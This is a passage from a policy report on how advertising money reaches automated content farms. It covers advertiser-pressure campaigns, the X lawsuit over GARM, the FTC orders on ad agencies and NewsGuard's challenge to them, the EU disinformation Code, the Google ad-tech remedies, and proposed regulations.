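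The total would still depend on which list of sites was used. NewsGuard's would leave out recipe sites and quizzes, and DeepSee's would include many sites that earn nothing. Using two or three lists would show how much the total changes with the definition of a content farm. Shared accounts would also cause errors, because an exchange that pays an intermediary for hundreds of sites would have to divide the payment by site before it could calculate the farms' share.

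ANA could improve its series by also reporting each quarter's MFA share for only the advertisers that took part in the previous quarter. That would show how much of the rise in early 2026 came from the 31 additional advertisers. It could also publish the share for web spending alone, so that the figure no longer falls just because advertisers move budgets to television.

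## Campaigns to withdraw advertising, and the legal action against them

Many companies don't know which sites their ads fund, so outsiders can sometimes cut off a site's ad money by publicly telling its advertisers where their ads appear. Activists have done this since 2016, mostly to political and misinformation sites. There seems to have been no comparable campaign against automated content farms, so the evidence on how well this works comes from well-known sites with loyal readers. In the United States, the agencies and rating companies that help advertisers avoid such sites have since faced government investigations and orders. Those orders affect how an agency may choose sites for its clients, including whether it can exclude a content farm.

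### How a campaign works

Sleeping Giants, an anonymous Twitter account, appeared just after the 2016 American election and first targeted Breitbart News, a far-right news site. *Revealed* (Maheshwari, 2018) reports that the account asked people to collect screenshots of ads on Breitbart and question the brands about them. It guessed correctly that many of the brands did not know where their ads were running.

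Suppose an activist sees the shoe company's ad on a site like this. The activist posts a screenshot and tags the company, and followers add complaints. The company tells its agency to put the site on an exclusion list, then announces that it has. The activist thanks the company publicly and moves on to the next advertiser. If the company doesn't answer, or its ads reappear, the activist posts again.

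These campaigns remove one advertiser from one site at a time. An ad exchange can cut a site off from every advertiser that buys through it, so some campaigners press the exchanges instead. Nandini Jammi, who helped run Sleeping Giants, later co-founded Check My Ads, which asks advertising technology companies to drop publishers. There seem to be no published measurements of how much income sites have lost because of its campaigns.

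### Breitbart's lost advertisers

Early in the campaign, Sleeping Giants told Digiday that more than 1,300 brands had excluded Breitbart. The number later reached nearly 2,900, according to The Gazette's *Finger pushing*, which noted that the figure was hard to confirm because some ads came back. An exclusion in one buying platform doesn't carry over to another, so a company that changes its agency or platform can easily start funding the site again.

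The campaign also reached advertising agencies. Fortune (2017) reported on a leaked memo in which an Australian agency owned by Omnicom, one of the world's largest advertising groups, told staff that many clients wanted to avoid Breitbart. The memo mentioned Sleeping Giants by name.

The amount of money Breitbart lost is much less clear. The company told The Gazette that it had not calculated the figure. Jonathan Mendez, who ran the advertising technology company Yieldbot, told Digiday that the protests would not derail Breitbart because many advertisers care only about clicks and sales. This is plausible because when one brand leaves the auction, the next-highest bidder wins the impression, and the site loses only the difference between the two bids. If the brands that left had typically bid 10% more than their replacements, the site would lose about 9% of its income from those impressions.

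There were also plenty of other advertisers that could replace those that left. The 2,900 companies that left Breitbart equal about 7% of the 42,595 advertisers in Ahmad and colleagues' data. But those companies were probably larger than average, because activists get more attention by tagging a famous brand.

### What researchers measured in Brazil

The best measurements are of Sleeping Giants Brasil, which started in May 2020 and had more than 400,000 followers within a month. *Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) studied the group's campaigns against three outlets that the group accused of spreading false news. Between May and September 2020, the group made 192 initial requests to companies to remove their ads.

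Companies answered 167 of the 192 requests, and the campaign accepted the answers to 161 (84% of all requests). About 90% of the answers came within a week and 46% within a day. The campaign complained again about returning ads in only three cases. These figures probably overstate how completely the ads disappeared. The researchers did not check the companies' public statements against the site, and they counted a returning ad only if the campaign noticed it and posted about it before the data ended in September.

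Companies that received more mentions per minute answered faster. But the researchers counted mentions only until the company answered, and mentions peaked in the first 12 hours. A company that answered quickly would therefore have a high rate even if the pressure had made no difference. Companies that never answered received about as many mentions as the others.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the outlets lost attention. For each outlet, they estimated how many Google searches and Twitter reactions it would have had without the campaign, using data from similar outlets that the campaign had not targeted. They then compared the estimate with the actual numbers over the next 25 weeks.

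| Outlet | Initial requests to advertisers | Searches compared with estimate | Twitter reactions compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jornal da Cidade | 59 | −0.5% | +28.7% |
| Brasil Sem Medo | 126 | −12.9% | −36.1% |
| Conexão Política | 7 | +36.4% | −31.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The test was too weak to distinguish even a 36% fall from chance, so a moderate effect remains possible. Companies that heard about the campaign could also have started avoiding similar sites, including the comparison outlets, which would hide part of the campaign's effect.

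The study didn't measure income, count the articles the outlets published or check whether new advertisers replaced the old ones. The campaign estimated that sites spreading fake news had lost 5.4 million reais of advertising in ten months, according to a 2021 article in the newspaper O Globo cited by Ribeiro and colleagues. The campaign had an obvious interest in reporting a large number. Even if the estimate is right, an outlet can lose advertising and keep its readers, especially if it has political supporters who will pay to keep it going.

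Tweets that mentioned companies that ignored the campaign became more hostile, then returned to normal within a month. This suggests that a company can often wait out a public complaint. The finding is consistent with the gift-card experiment, in which some shoppers switched companies after learning about such ads, because people can change what they buy without tweeting about it.

### Why campaigns fit content farms poorly

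Sleeping Giants Brasil targeted three outlets in about four months. At that rate, a campaign against the 3,006 content farms that NewsGuard had listed by March 2026 would take about 334 years, and the list was still growing. Posting hundreds of addresses at once would be faster, but a company that excluded them all would be using an exclusion list, which it can already buy from a brand-safety vendor.

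The sites also change too quickly for these campaigns. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (Araujo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that Brazilian fake-news sites have newer registrations and shorter lives than credible sites, and are more likely to use foreign hosts. Content farms are probably at least as short-lived, because they are cheap to move. A reply within a week is quick when a company's ads are on Breitbart, but a content farm's owner could have moved the site by then.

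A campaign also needs public anger. Initial requests from Sleeping Giants Brasil drew an average of more than 5,400 likes, replies and retweets each. A screenshot of a shoe ad beside a generated recipe would probably get far fewer, and few of the campaign's followers would have heard of the site. Some farms are easier targets, such as those that publish frightening health advice or invent stories about the brands that advertise on them.

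Activists also take legal and personal risks. One of the Brazilian outlets sued, and a judge ordered Twitter to disclose information about the people behind the account. The order was later overturned, but the founders revealed their identities amid threats. Araujo and colleagues write that people who publish lists of fake-news sites in Brazil face intimidation and costly lawsuits. An opposing campaign called Awake Giants urged companies to keep their ads on the sites, but it had little effect, according to Tech Policy Press.

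If a campaign did reach a farm's advertisers, it might do more damage than the campaign against Breitbart did. An arbitrage site has a thin profit margin and no loyal readers to ask for donations. But campaigners would have to find thousands of sites and keep up with them, so they would do better to expose an owner or a whole network. Futurism did this with Brown Brothers Media, which soon stopped publishing, though Google had dropped its sites at about the same time. Campaigners could also ask an exchange to close the account that a network's sites share.

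### GARM and X's lawsuit

Under American antitrust law, a company can normally decide on its own not to advertise somewhere, but an agreement between competitors to withhold advertising can be illegal. The main dispute over such agreements concerns the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up in 2019. GARM and an American agency group published a "brand safety floor", a list of the kinds of content that advertising should not support. Law360's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is A Risk* (2026) explains that the first categories, such as piracy and spam, were uncontroversial. The groups added misinformation in June 2022.

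In July 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating its members to withhold advertising from platforms and news outlets they disliked. In August, X, formerly Twitter, sued the WFA and several large advertisers. It said at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought it, and dozens more had substantially cut their spending. The WFA closed GARM within days of the lawsuit but insisted that its standards had always been voluntary.

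Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reported her finding that X had not shown any harm of the kind that antitrust law covers. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, her reasons were that X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help a rival social network take over the market, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. They had only decided not to buy from X themselves. Boyle permanently dismissed the claims against most defendants, and dismissed the rest because her court had no jurisdiction over those defendants.

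X appealed. It settled with the WFA in July 2026, and the WFA agreed not to restart GARM or create anything similar, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. In a joint statement quoted in Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026), the two said that brands and platforms would both benefit from "brand-safety innovation".

X's appeal in its suit against ten advertisers continues. X calls their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026), and the Justice Department supports the appeal (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). In November, the advertisers replied that X had lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute took neither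 side on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. It argues that Boyle should have asked that question directly instead of asking whether X had suffered the right type of harm.

If the dismissal stands, a content farm would have little chance of winning a similar case against advertisers that refused to buy its space. If X wins, advertisers would have more reason to decide separately which sites to avoid, even when everyone agrees that a site is worthless.

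### What the FTC orders forbid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, has taken action against advertising agencies instead of advertisers. It began with Omnicom, which needed FTC approval to buy a rival, the Interpublic Group (IPG). The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 26 September 2025 allowed the purchase on conditions. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled with them the same day. Havas settled in June, and the FTC describes it as the last of the "Big Six" agencies to come under such an order. Law360 puts the six companies' combined buying power in the United States at more than $81 billion.

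The orders prevent an agency from choosing sites for its clients on what they call "Covered Bases":

- political or ideological viewpoints, including views about whether news is true or is "misinformation"
- adherence to journalistic standards set by someone else
- commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion

An agency may not use exclusion lists, inclusion lists or ratings based on these criteria to decide where clients' ads go, or agree with another company to direct clients' spending that way. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's American media-buying business, also bans agreements with other agencies to limit business with any publisher over its news or political or social commentary, whatever the reason for the agreement. Law360 describes the three April orders as materially identical.

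The orders do not bind advertisers, which can still refuse to fund any site for any reason, including the site's politics, and can tell their agencies to carry out that decision. They can also hire someone else to make a list of sites to exclude. But an agency under the orders can't offer its other clients a list based on the forbidden criteria. The Omnicom order is stricter, because it stops the agency from passing on any client's list, apparently even one that contains only content farms.

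Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* points out that advertisers will therefore have to do more of the research behind their lists. A large bank has the resources for that, but a small company that relied on its agency's standard settings may not bother. The agencies must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested because of political ideology. They don't have to name the clients in that count, but some advertisers may still prefer not to make such a request while a regulator is watching.

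Each order lasts ten years. A monitor checks the agency's compliance for the first five, unless the FTC's chairman ends the arrangement early.

### Whether agencies can still exclude content farms

The FTC's list omits most reasons for avoiding a content farm. An agency can exclude a site because it crowds its pages with ads, buys its visitors or uses a cheap template. The orders also leave out fraudulent content, which they don't define. The table gives one reading of how the text applies to different reasons, but no court has yet ruled on how the orders apply to content farms.

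| Reason for excluding a site | As the agency's standard policy | On a client's express instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded pages, bought visitors, template design | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fraud, such as fake downloads | Allowed | Allowed |
| Machine-written articles that nobody edits | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Low score on a rating company's journalism standards | Forbidden | Allowed |
| False or politically slanted news | Forbidden | Allowed |

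It is unclear whether an agency can exclude sites for machine-written text without a client's instruction. An agency that uses an AI-text detector and counts the ads on each page isn't judging anyone's viewpoint or journalism. But NewsGuard's feed of content farms includes a site only if it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI, and someone could argue that disclosure is a journalistic standard set by a third party. If so, an agency would need a client's instruction to use the feed. An agency could avoid the argument by using a list based only on layout, traffic and text, such as DeepSee's, or by asking each client to request the feed in writing.

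The reason for an exclusion can also be hard to prove. If an agency drops a political site for having too many ads but keeps a cookery site with just as many, the political site could complain to the monitor that the ad count was an excuse. The agency would have a good answer if it had written down its threshold in advance and applied it to both sites.

Agencies need to be more careful when they act together. The trade associations' shared definition of an MFA site is not in itself an agreement to avoid such sites. But if WPP and Publicis agreed to boycott a generated news site because of its quality, they would seem to break the ban on agreements about publishers' news content. An agreement to boycott a site with only recipes would probably fall outside that ban, but ordinary antitrust law would still apply.

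The orders place few restrictions on DSPs and exchanges. They do not require WPP to drop a buying platform over the platform's own policies, so a platform like The Trade Desk can keep blocking MFA sites for all its customers. Campaigners can also still ask an exchange to remove a content farm.

### The case for the FTC's orders

Competitors can harm their customers by agreeing on quality as well as on price. The FTC says the agencies should have been competing over brand safety. It says they once judged sites differently, so a client that disliked one agency's standards could choose another agency. The FTC argues that by agreeing on a common minimum standard, the agencies took away that choice and protected themselves from having to offer something better or cheaper.

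According to Law360, the complaint quotes an executive at the agencies' trade association as saying that on brand safety, "media agencies have to put competition aside". It also quotes messages saying that the agencies should "speak as a single entity". The FTC feared that the agencies would start again, because trade association executives had discussed waiting until after the 2024 election to see "where the political chips fall".

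Such an agreement can also hurt publishers. If one agency wrongly labels a small news site as misinformation, the site can still sell ad space to the other agencies' clients. If all six use the same label, it loses most of its large advertisers at once and may have to cut its reporting. PPC Land describes a similar argument in the Omnicom complaint. The FTC says NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index used the misinformation category to promote cutting off political views they disliked.

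These claims have never gone to trial. The agencies settled without admitting they had broken the law, and the WFA says members were free to ignore GARM's standards. Boyle's ruling doesn't resolve the claims either, because X sued as a seller of ad space, while the FTC says the agencies harmed the advertisers who hired them.

Besides ending an agreement, the orders also stop a single agency from using ratings of journalism as its standard policy, even if it chose that policy independently. The FTC's best defence is that agencies could recreate the old floor without meeting if they all used the same rating company. But six agencies could also choose the same ratings because their clients find them useful, and in that case the orders remove a service that competition had produced.

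### The First Amendment cases

NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its opinions, and that its ratings of news sites are journalism, which the First Amendment protects from government retaliation. NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that it is not the government's role to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". Its lawyers at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) say the FTC drafted and amended the Omnicom condition to make sure it covered NewsGuard's ratings. The condition's wording partly supports this claim, since "journalistic standards or ethics established or set by a Third Party" is a fair description of what NewsGuard sells.

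The company also relies on public statements by Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. In November 2024, before becoming chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, including the identities of the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard gave the agency more than 41,000 pages, but the FTC's staff kept asking for more, and the company sued in February 2026.

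The FTC denies retaliating. When it refused in March to cancel the demand, it said NewsGuard had not shown that the investigation would deter an ordinary person from speaking, or that the company's ratings had caused it. It also told the court that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). If the FTC suspected that agencies were using NewsGuard's ratings in an illegal agreement, it would have had a legitimate reason to ask for some of the company's records, but that alone would not justify a demand covering nearly all of NewsGuard's work.

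Media Matters, a left-leaning media monitoring group, has had more success with a similar argument. In November 2023, it reported that ads for Apple, IBM and other brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. The FTC later demanded its records too. On 15 August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters would probably prove the FTC had acted with "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. She wrote that the case "presents a straightforward First Amendment violation", the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported. The FTC appealed. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that favours NewsGuard, says the appeal judges have sounded deeply sceptical of the FTC's position.

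That ruling matters to anyone who investigates advertising, because Media Matters had found an ad and shown where it ran, which is the first step in every campaign. Researchers would have good reason not to publish a screenshot if doing so could force them to hand over years of records.

### Where NewsGuard's appeal stands

The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records on 16 April 2026, a day after it settled with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made matters worse by barring three more agency groups from using its ratings without a client's instruction. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the dispute was about "whether brands have the information they need", according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

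Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to suspend the Omnicom condition while the case continued. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, she said the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. She allowed NewsGuard to ask again, but it appealed at once. Media Matters had a stronger argument for irreparable harm, because the FTC was still demanding its records when Sooknanan ruled.

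In its appeal, NewsGuard argued that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, told the judges that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", as MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reported. The judges asked NewsGuard what harm the investigation and the Omnicom settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No decision had been reported by early December.

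Harm is hard for NewsGuard to prove because any advertiser can still ask its agency to use the ratings. The company would need evidence of clients who stopped using them because their agency could no longer offer them as standard. A victory might also have limited effect at first, because the injunction NewsGuard requested concerns Omnicom. A federal court in Texas approved the orders on WPP, Publicis, Dentsu and Havas, and those would probably stay in force until someone challenged them separately.

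## Rules that governments have adopted or proposed

American regulators have restricted ad agencies that avoid misinformation sites, while the European Union has pressed ad companies to avoid them more carefully. Neither seems to have a rule specifically about the funding of automated content farms. The closest rules deal with disinformation, competition between ad companies, governments' own advertising and labels on machine-written text.

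### The EU's Code on disinformation

Google, Facebook, Twitter and parts of the advertising industry agreed on a Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and the EU issued a stricter version in June 2022. Signatories committed to keep ads away from disinformation and to stop ads that contain it. By July 2024 the Code had 44 signatories, including Google and Microsoft. The Code was self-regulatory, so a company that broke its commitments mainly risked damage to its reputation.

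The Code gained some legal force in 2025 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission, independent auditors have checked signatories' commitments every year since 1 July 2025. The Commission also uses the Code as a benchmark for Article 35 of the DSA, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks from their services.

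All the major platforms except X joined the new arrangement, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. The *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) also lists as signatories NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, the two rating companies that the FTC accused of promoting political boycotts.

Each company chooses which commitments to accept. The pro-democracy group Democracy Reporting International found that platforms reduced the number they accepted by 31% shortly before the change. Google Ads, for example, withdrew from every commitment to work with fact-checkers. The group's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* links the cuts to the stronger enforcement that was coming.

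The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but the Code remains voluntary. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* notes that any signatory may withdraw. Large platforms are still under indirect pressure to stay, because one that follows the whole Code can use that as evidence that it is reducing risks, while one that leaves has to show this in some other way.

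This pressure is weak for most ad companies. An exchange that sells space on other companies' websites isn't a large platform or search engine, so Article 35 probably doesn't apply to it. The audits cover Google's ad business because Google also runs large platforms and a search engine, and has signed the Code. An independent exchange that never signed has no commitments to audit. Even a company that kept every commitment could still fund machine-written recipes, because the Code covers only disinformation.

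### Did the 2022 Code reduce funding?

*Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined whether ad networks stopped working with misinformation sites after the 2022 Code. The researchers merged several lists into a single list of 2,469 sites and found an ads.txt file on 1,132 of them in January 2024. For the before-and-after comparison, they used 461 sites that also had a file in December 2021, six months before the Code, and had at least one confirmed tie to an ad network. They counted as ties only direct accounts that the network's sellers.json file confirmed.

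Six of the nine largest networks had dropped at most 5.4% of the sites, while Google had dropped 51%, Lijit 43% and Amazon 37%. But these larger cuts fell mostly on sites with few visitors. Google had dropped 96% of the sites in the bottom fifth by traffic and almost none of the most popular ones. Amazon and Microsoft's AppNexus worked with more of the popular sites than before.

An advertising network can drop half its misinformation sites and barely reduce the sites' total income. Suppose it works with 80 such sites that get 10,000 visits a month each and 20 that get a million each. Even if it drops all 80 small sites, it loses only about 4% of the visits.

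The researchers also checked which companies were still delivering ads. They built six browsing profiles, one male and one female in each of the Netherlands, Greece and the United States, plus one with no history. Their software visited the home page and one other page of each active site and clicked on the ads. It found ads on 392 sites. Google served ads on 272 of these (69%), Revcontent on 81 (21%) and Microsoft on 35 (9%). The advertisers included 23 Fortune 500 companies.

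The 69% is a share of only the sites that carried ads. The 272 sites that Google funded make up 11% of the full list, although many sites on that list were no longer active. Google was still funding these sites after the Code, but there is no equivalent figure from before it to show whether Google was funding fewer.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues conclude that the Code has not had a significant impact. Their evidence shows that large networks kept working with popular misinformation sites, which signatories had promised to stop doing. It is weaker evidence about the Code's effect, because the study had no control group of reliable sites. If networks had been adding sites of every kind during those two years, a flat number of misinformation sites would mean that something had kept that number from rising. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether the promised change had happened,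 not what caused it. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't support a claim about the Code's impact.

The choice of sites could also hide an effect. A site that closed, or that deleted its ads.txt file after losing its ads, dropped out of the comparison. The researchers sorted sites by traffic in January 2024, after the networks had made their cuts, so a site that shrank because it lost its ads would count as unpopular. They looked separately at changes in popularity, but the main comparison uses the later figures. The account files also apply worldwide, so they can't show whether a network had cut off ads for European visitors only.

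Most content farms are small, but whether Google would drop them depends on why it dropped the small misinformation sites. If its reviewers found false claims on those sites, a farm with bland articles would be safe. If Google was closing accounts that had stopped earning money, any active farm would be safe.

### The competition cases against Google

Google runs both an ad exchange, AdX, and an ad server that many publishers use, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). In April 2025, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. The Justice Department then asked her to order Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, according to PPC Land. Under the proposal, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years.

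Brinkema refused all of this on 2 September 2026. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* that she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the judge thought a sale would be too complex and faulted the government for not having a buyer. Montoya considers this criticism unfair because interested companies had testified that they couldn't commit to buying AdX before examining it.

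The judge ordered changes in Google's conduct instead:

- AdX must send bids to rival ad servers and to Prebid, free software that publishers use to offer a slot to several exchanges at once.
- Publishers may set a higher minimum price for Google than for other exchanges, which Google's pricing rules had prevented.
- Google may not bring back "Last Look", which let it see the best rival bid and beat it by a small amount.
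- Google Ads, its buying tool for smaller advertisers, may not favour Google's own exchange or ad server when it bids for display ads on the open web.

The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) called the ruling a significant victory but said the department was still considering its options. The remedies will last six years, though Montoya says the government wanted 15.

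The remedies have not yet taken effect. On 2 October, the government and Google filed a joint draft of the final judgment, with their competing versions of disputed passages in brackets. The government wants Google to open its ad exchange within six months, while Google wants 12 months, and up to 24 for publishers outside the United States (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Judge Brinkema had not signed the judgment by 6 October, and there seem to be no reports that she has signed it since.

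Many content farms would hardly notice the changes, because the draft excludes AdSense and native ads.

The EU reached a similar finding about Google's conduct but may choose a different remedy. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for breaking EU competition law (*Google*, 2025). The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of Google's business would end its conflicts of interest (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026). It first asked Google to propose its own solution. Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) calls the American ruling a new obstacle to a breakup. No final EU decision on remedies had been reported by early December.

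### Would more competition fund fewer farms?

Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, argues that Google's dominance has fuelled disinformation and reduced the range of views online. Macpherson is policy director at Public Knowledge, a consumer group that favours stronger action against Google. One possible reason is that advertisers and publishers who depend on Google can't easily punish it for selling space on bad sites. If they could leave, exchanges would have more reason to compete on quality. Some already seem to do so, since several large exchanges in ANA's 2023 study had almost no MFA spending.

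More competition could also lower fees, which would let both publishers of real journalism and content farms keep more of each dollar. If exchanges halved the 10.4 cents they take from the shoe company's dollar, the site would receive 67.2 cents instead of 62, or about 8% more. The slideshow site that buys visitors at 5 cents each would then earn 7.8 cents a visit instead of 7.2, and its profit would rise by 27%. The profit on a newspaper article that cost $50 and earned $90 would rise by only 19%, because lower fees raise profit by a smaller percentage when the margin is wider.

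More exchanges would also give a rejected site more places to apply. TAG found that smaller exchanges tend to carry more slop. Suppose large exchanges have 90% of spending and a slop share of 1.3%, while small ones have the other 10% and a slop share of 6%. Slop then receives about 1.8% of all spending. If the small exchanges doubled their business and their slop share stayed the same, slop would receive about 2.2%.

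That share might change, though. Small exchanges may have so much slop partly because good publishers had little choice but to sell through Google. If those publishers moved, slop would make up a smaller share of what the small exchanges sell. A dominant company could do more than any other to cut off farms' ad funding, but Google has kept its ties with popular misinformation sites despite signing the Code.

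Opening the market seems more likely to help content farms than to hurt them unless buyers also become more selective. Large advertisers could use the extra choice to drop bad exchanges, but a small business that lets an automated system spend its budget probably would not.

### Proposals, and which of them are law

In March 2026, the Forum on Information and Democracy published a list of recommended measures for governments, based on advice from more than 40 experts. Some of the measures resemble existing laws.

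| Measure | Who proposes or has adopted it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on sellers | Forum on Information and Democracy | Recommendation |
| Records of where each ad ran | Forum on Information and Democracy; EU | Recommendation; partly law in the EU |
| Independent audits | EU | In force for large platforms that signed the Code |
| Share of government advertising for news | Forum on Information and Democracy; Ontario; New York City | Recommendation; in force in Ontario and New York City |
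| Tax credits for ads in public-interest news | Forum on Information and Democracy | Recommendation |
| Labels on machine-written text | China; EU | Law, with exceptions in the EU |

**Identity checks.** The Forum wants every intermediary to verify who owns the sites, advertisers and verification companies it deals with, and to keep records that a regulator can inspect. Banks have similar duties to know their customers. These checks would make it harder for the operators of a network like AutoBait to return under another name after an exchange had banned them. They would not have stopped Brown Brothers Media, a registered company whose owners used their own names.

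The cost of checks could push small sites into shared accounts. If a check cost an exchange $50, a site would have to earn about $300 before the exchange's 10.4 cents per dollar covered it. An exchange might then send smaller sites to an intermediary, and the seller files already don't show which sites share an account there. The rule would work better if the intermediary also had to check each client and give the client's identity to the exchange.

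The Forum asks governments to require clear information about where ads appear, who receives the money and what kind of content it funds. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest ad services, including Google's, to give advertisers the data they need to verify their ad placements independently. But advertisers have to request the data and check it themselves, and the rule doesn't cover smaller exchanges.

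In the United States, Senator Mike Lee introduced the AMERICA Act in 2023. It would have required large ad companies to act in their customers' best interests and to give those customers records to prove it. Companies with more than $20 billion a year in digital advertising revenue would also have had to give up parts of their business, much as the Justice Department later asked Google to do. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

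Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) check whether signatories kept their commitments, not how much money reached each site. They could measure the problem better by asking Google what it had paid to the sites on a published list. The Forum instead wants legally binding standards for measuring the size of a site's audience. Such standards might expose sites that inflate their visitor numbers, but they would not affect content farms with real visitors.

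**Government advertising.** A government can change how it buys advertising without regulating anyone. Since 2024, Ontario has required its ministries and four large public agencies to spend at least 25% of their advertising budgets with publishers based in the province. A 2021 New York City law directs city agencies to try to place at least half of their print and digital-publication advertising with community and ethnic media.

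These rules help local news more than they hurt content farms. If a city spends $1 million a year on web ads and 1% of it goes to MFA sites, a perfect exclusion list would keep $10,000 from those sites. Moving half the budget to local newspapers would give them $500,000, which is as much as 23 papers the size of the one in the earlier example earn from ads in a year. The city could do both by buying ads only from a list of reviewed publishers.

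**Support for vetted news.** The Forum also proposes tax credits for companies that advertise in public-interest media. If an ordinary site charges $4 per thousand impressions and an MFA site charges $3, a 25% credit would make them cost the same. The Forum would go further and give companies a "democratic responsibility" to spend part of their advertising budgets on such media. It also wants buying and selling platforms to let news outlets identify themselves, so that filters don't block them by mistake. Someone would have to verify these claims, because content farms would also identify themselves as news outlets.

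China has required labels on AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video since September 2025. The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule, due to apply from August 2026, that requires labels on machine-written text informing the public about matters of public interest. A publisher doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A farm could claim this exception by hiring one editor to approve hundreds of articles a day. A farm that publishes recipes or quizzes would probably fall outside the rule anyway.

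Labels written for readers also do little to help advertisers, because the bid request has no field for them. A law requiring labels on text would help advertisers more if exchanges also had to include the label in the bid request.

### Who decides which news may earn money

The main objection to such rules is that they could let the state choose which news outlets survive. A government that decides which sites count as disinformation, or which qualify for a tax credit, can punish its critics without banning anything they publish. The risk grows when governments change, because each new government inherits the powers its predecessor created. In its lawsuit, NewsGuard accuses the FTC of abusing its powers in a similar way.

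Spending programmes face this objection too, because public advertising can become a reward for friendly coverage, especially where newspapers are poor. The Forum accepts this and says that any programme needs strong safeguards against political influence and openness about who receives the contracts. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required public bodies in the EU to allocate advertising by criteria they publish in advance and to report each year which outlets received the money. These rules make favouritism easier to see, but officials still choose the criteria.

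Rules about identity and disclosure largely avoid the need for regulators to judge articles. An exchange can verify who owns a bank account, and an advertiser can learn which sites carried its ads and would then decide for itself what to fund. These rules also suit content farms better than rules about false claims do, because a farm's articles may be accurate but still not worth paying for.

Requiring sites to disclose their owners could harm some legitimate publishers. A journalist in exile, for example, may have good reason to hide who runs a site, and a hostile government could use an ownership register to find out. Ad exchanges could reduce that risk by checking identities privately and publishing only an account number that stays the same across all of an owner's sites. Buyers could then block every site in a network without learning the owner's name, although a regulator with access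 to the exchange's records could still identify the journalist.

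## The levers compared on one example site

A measure that ruins one content farm can leave another with most of its profit. Much depends on whether the owner pays for visitors, and a hypothetical site shows how much. Suppose it gets 10,000 visits a day and earns 7.2 cents from each, as in Rijo's slideshow example. The owner has spent $2,250 on 1,000 generated pages, and the site runs for 60 days before ad exchanges cut it off. Its profit over that life is:

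profit = days × visits per day × (revenue per visit − cost of a visitor) − cost of the pages

The site takes in $720 a day, or $43,200 in all. If visitors cost 5 cents each, the owner spends $30,000 on them and makes $10,950. If they come free from search, the owner makes $40,950.

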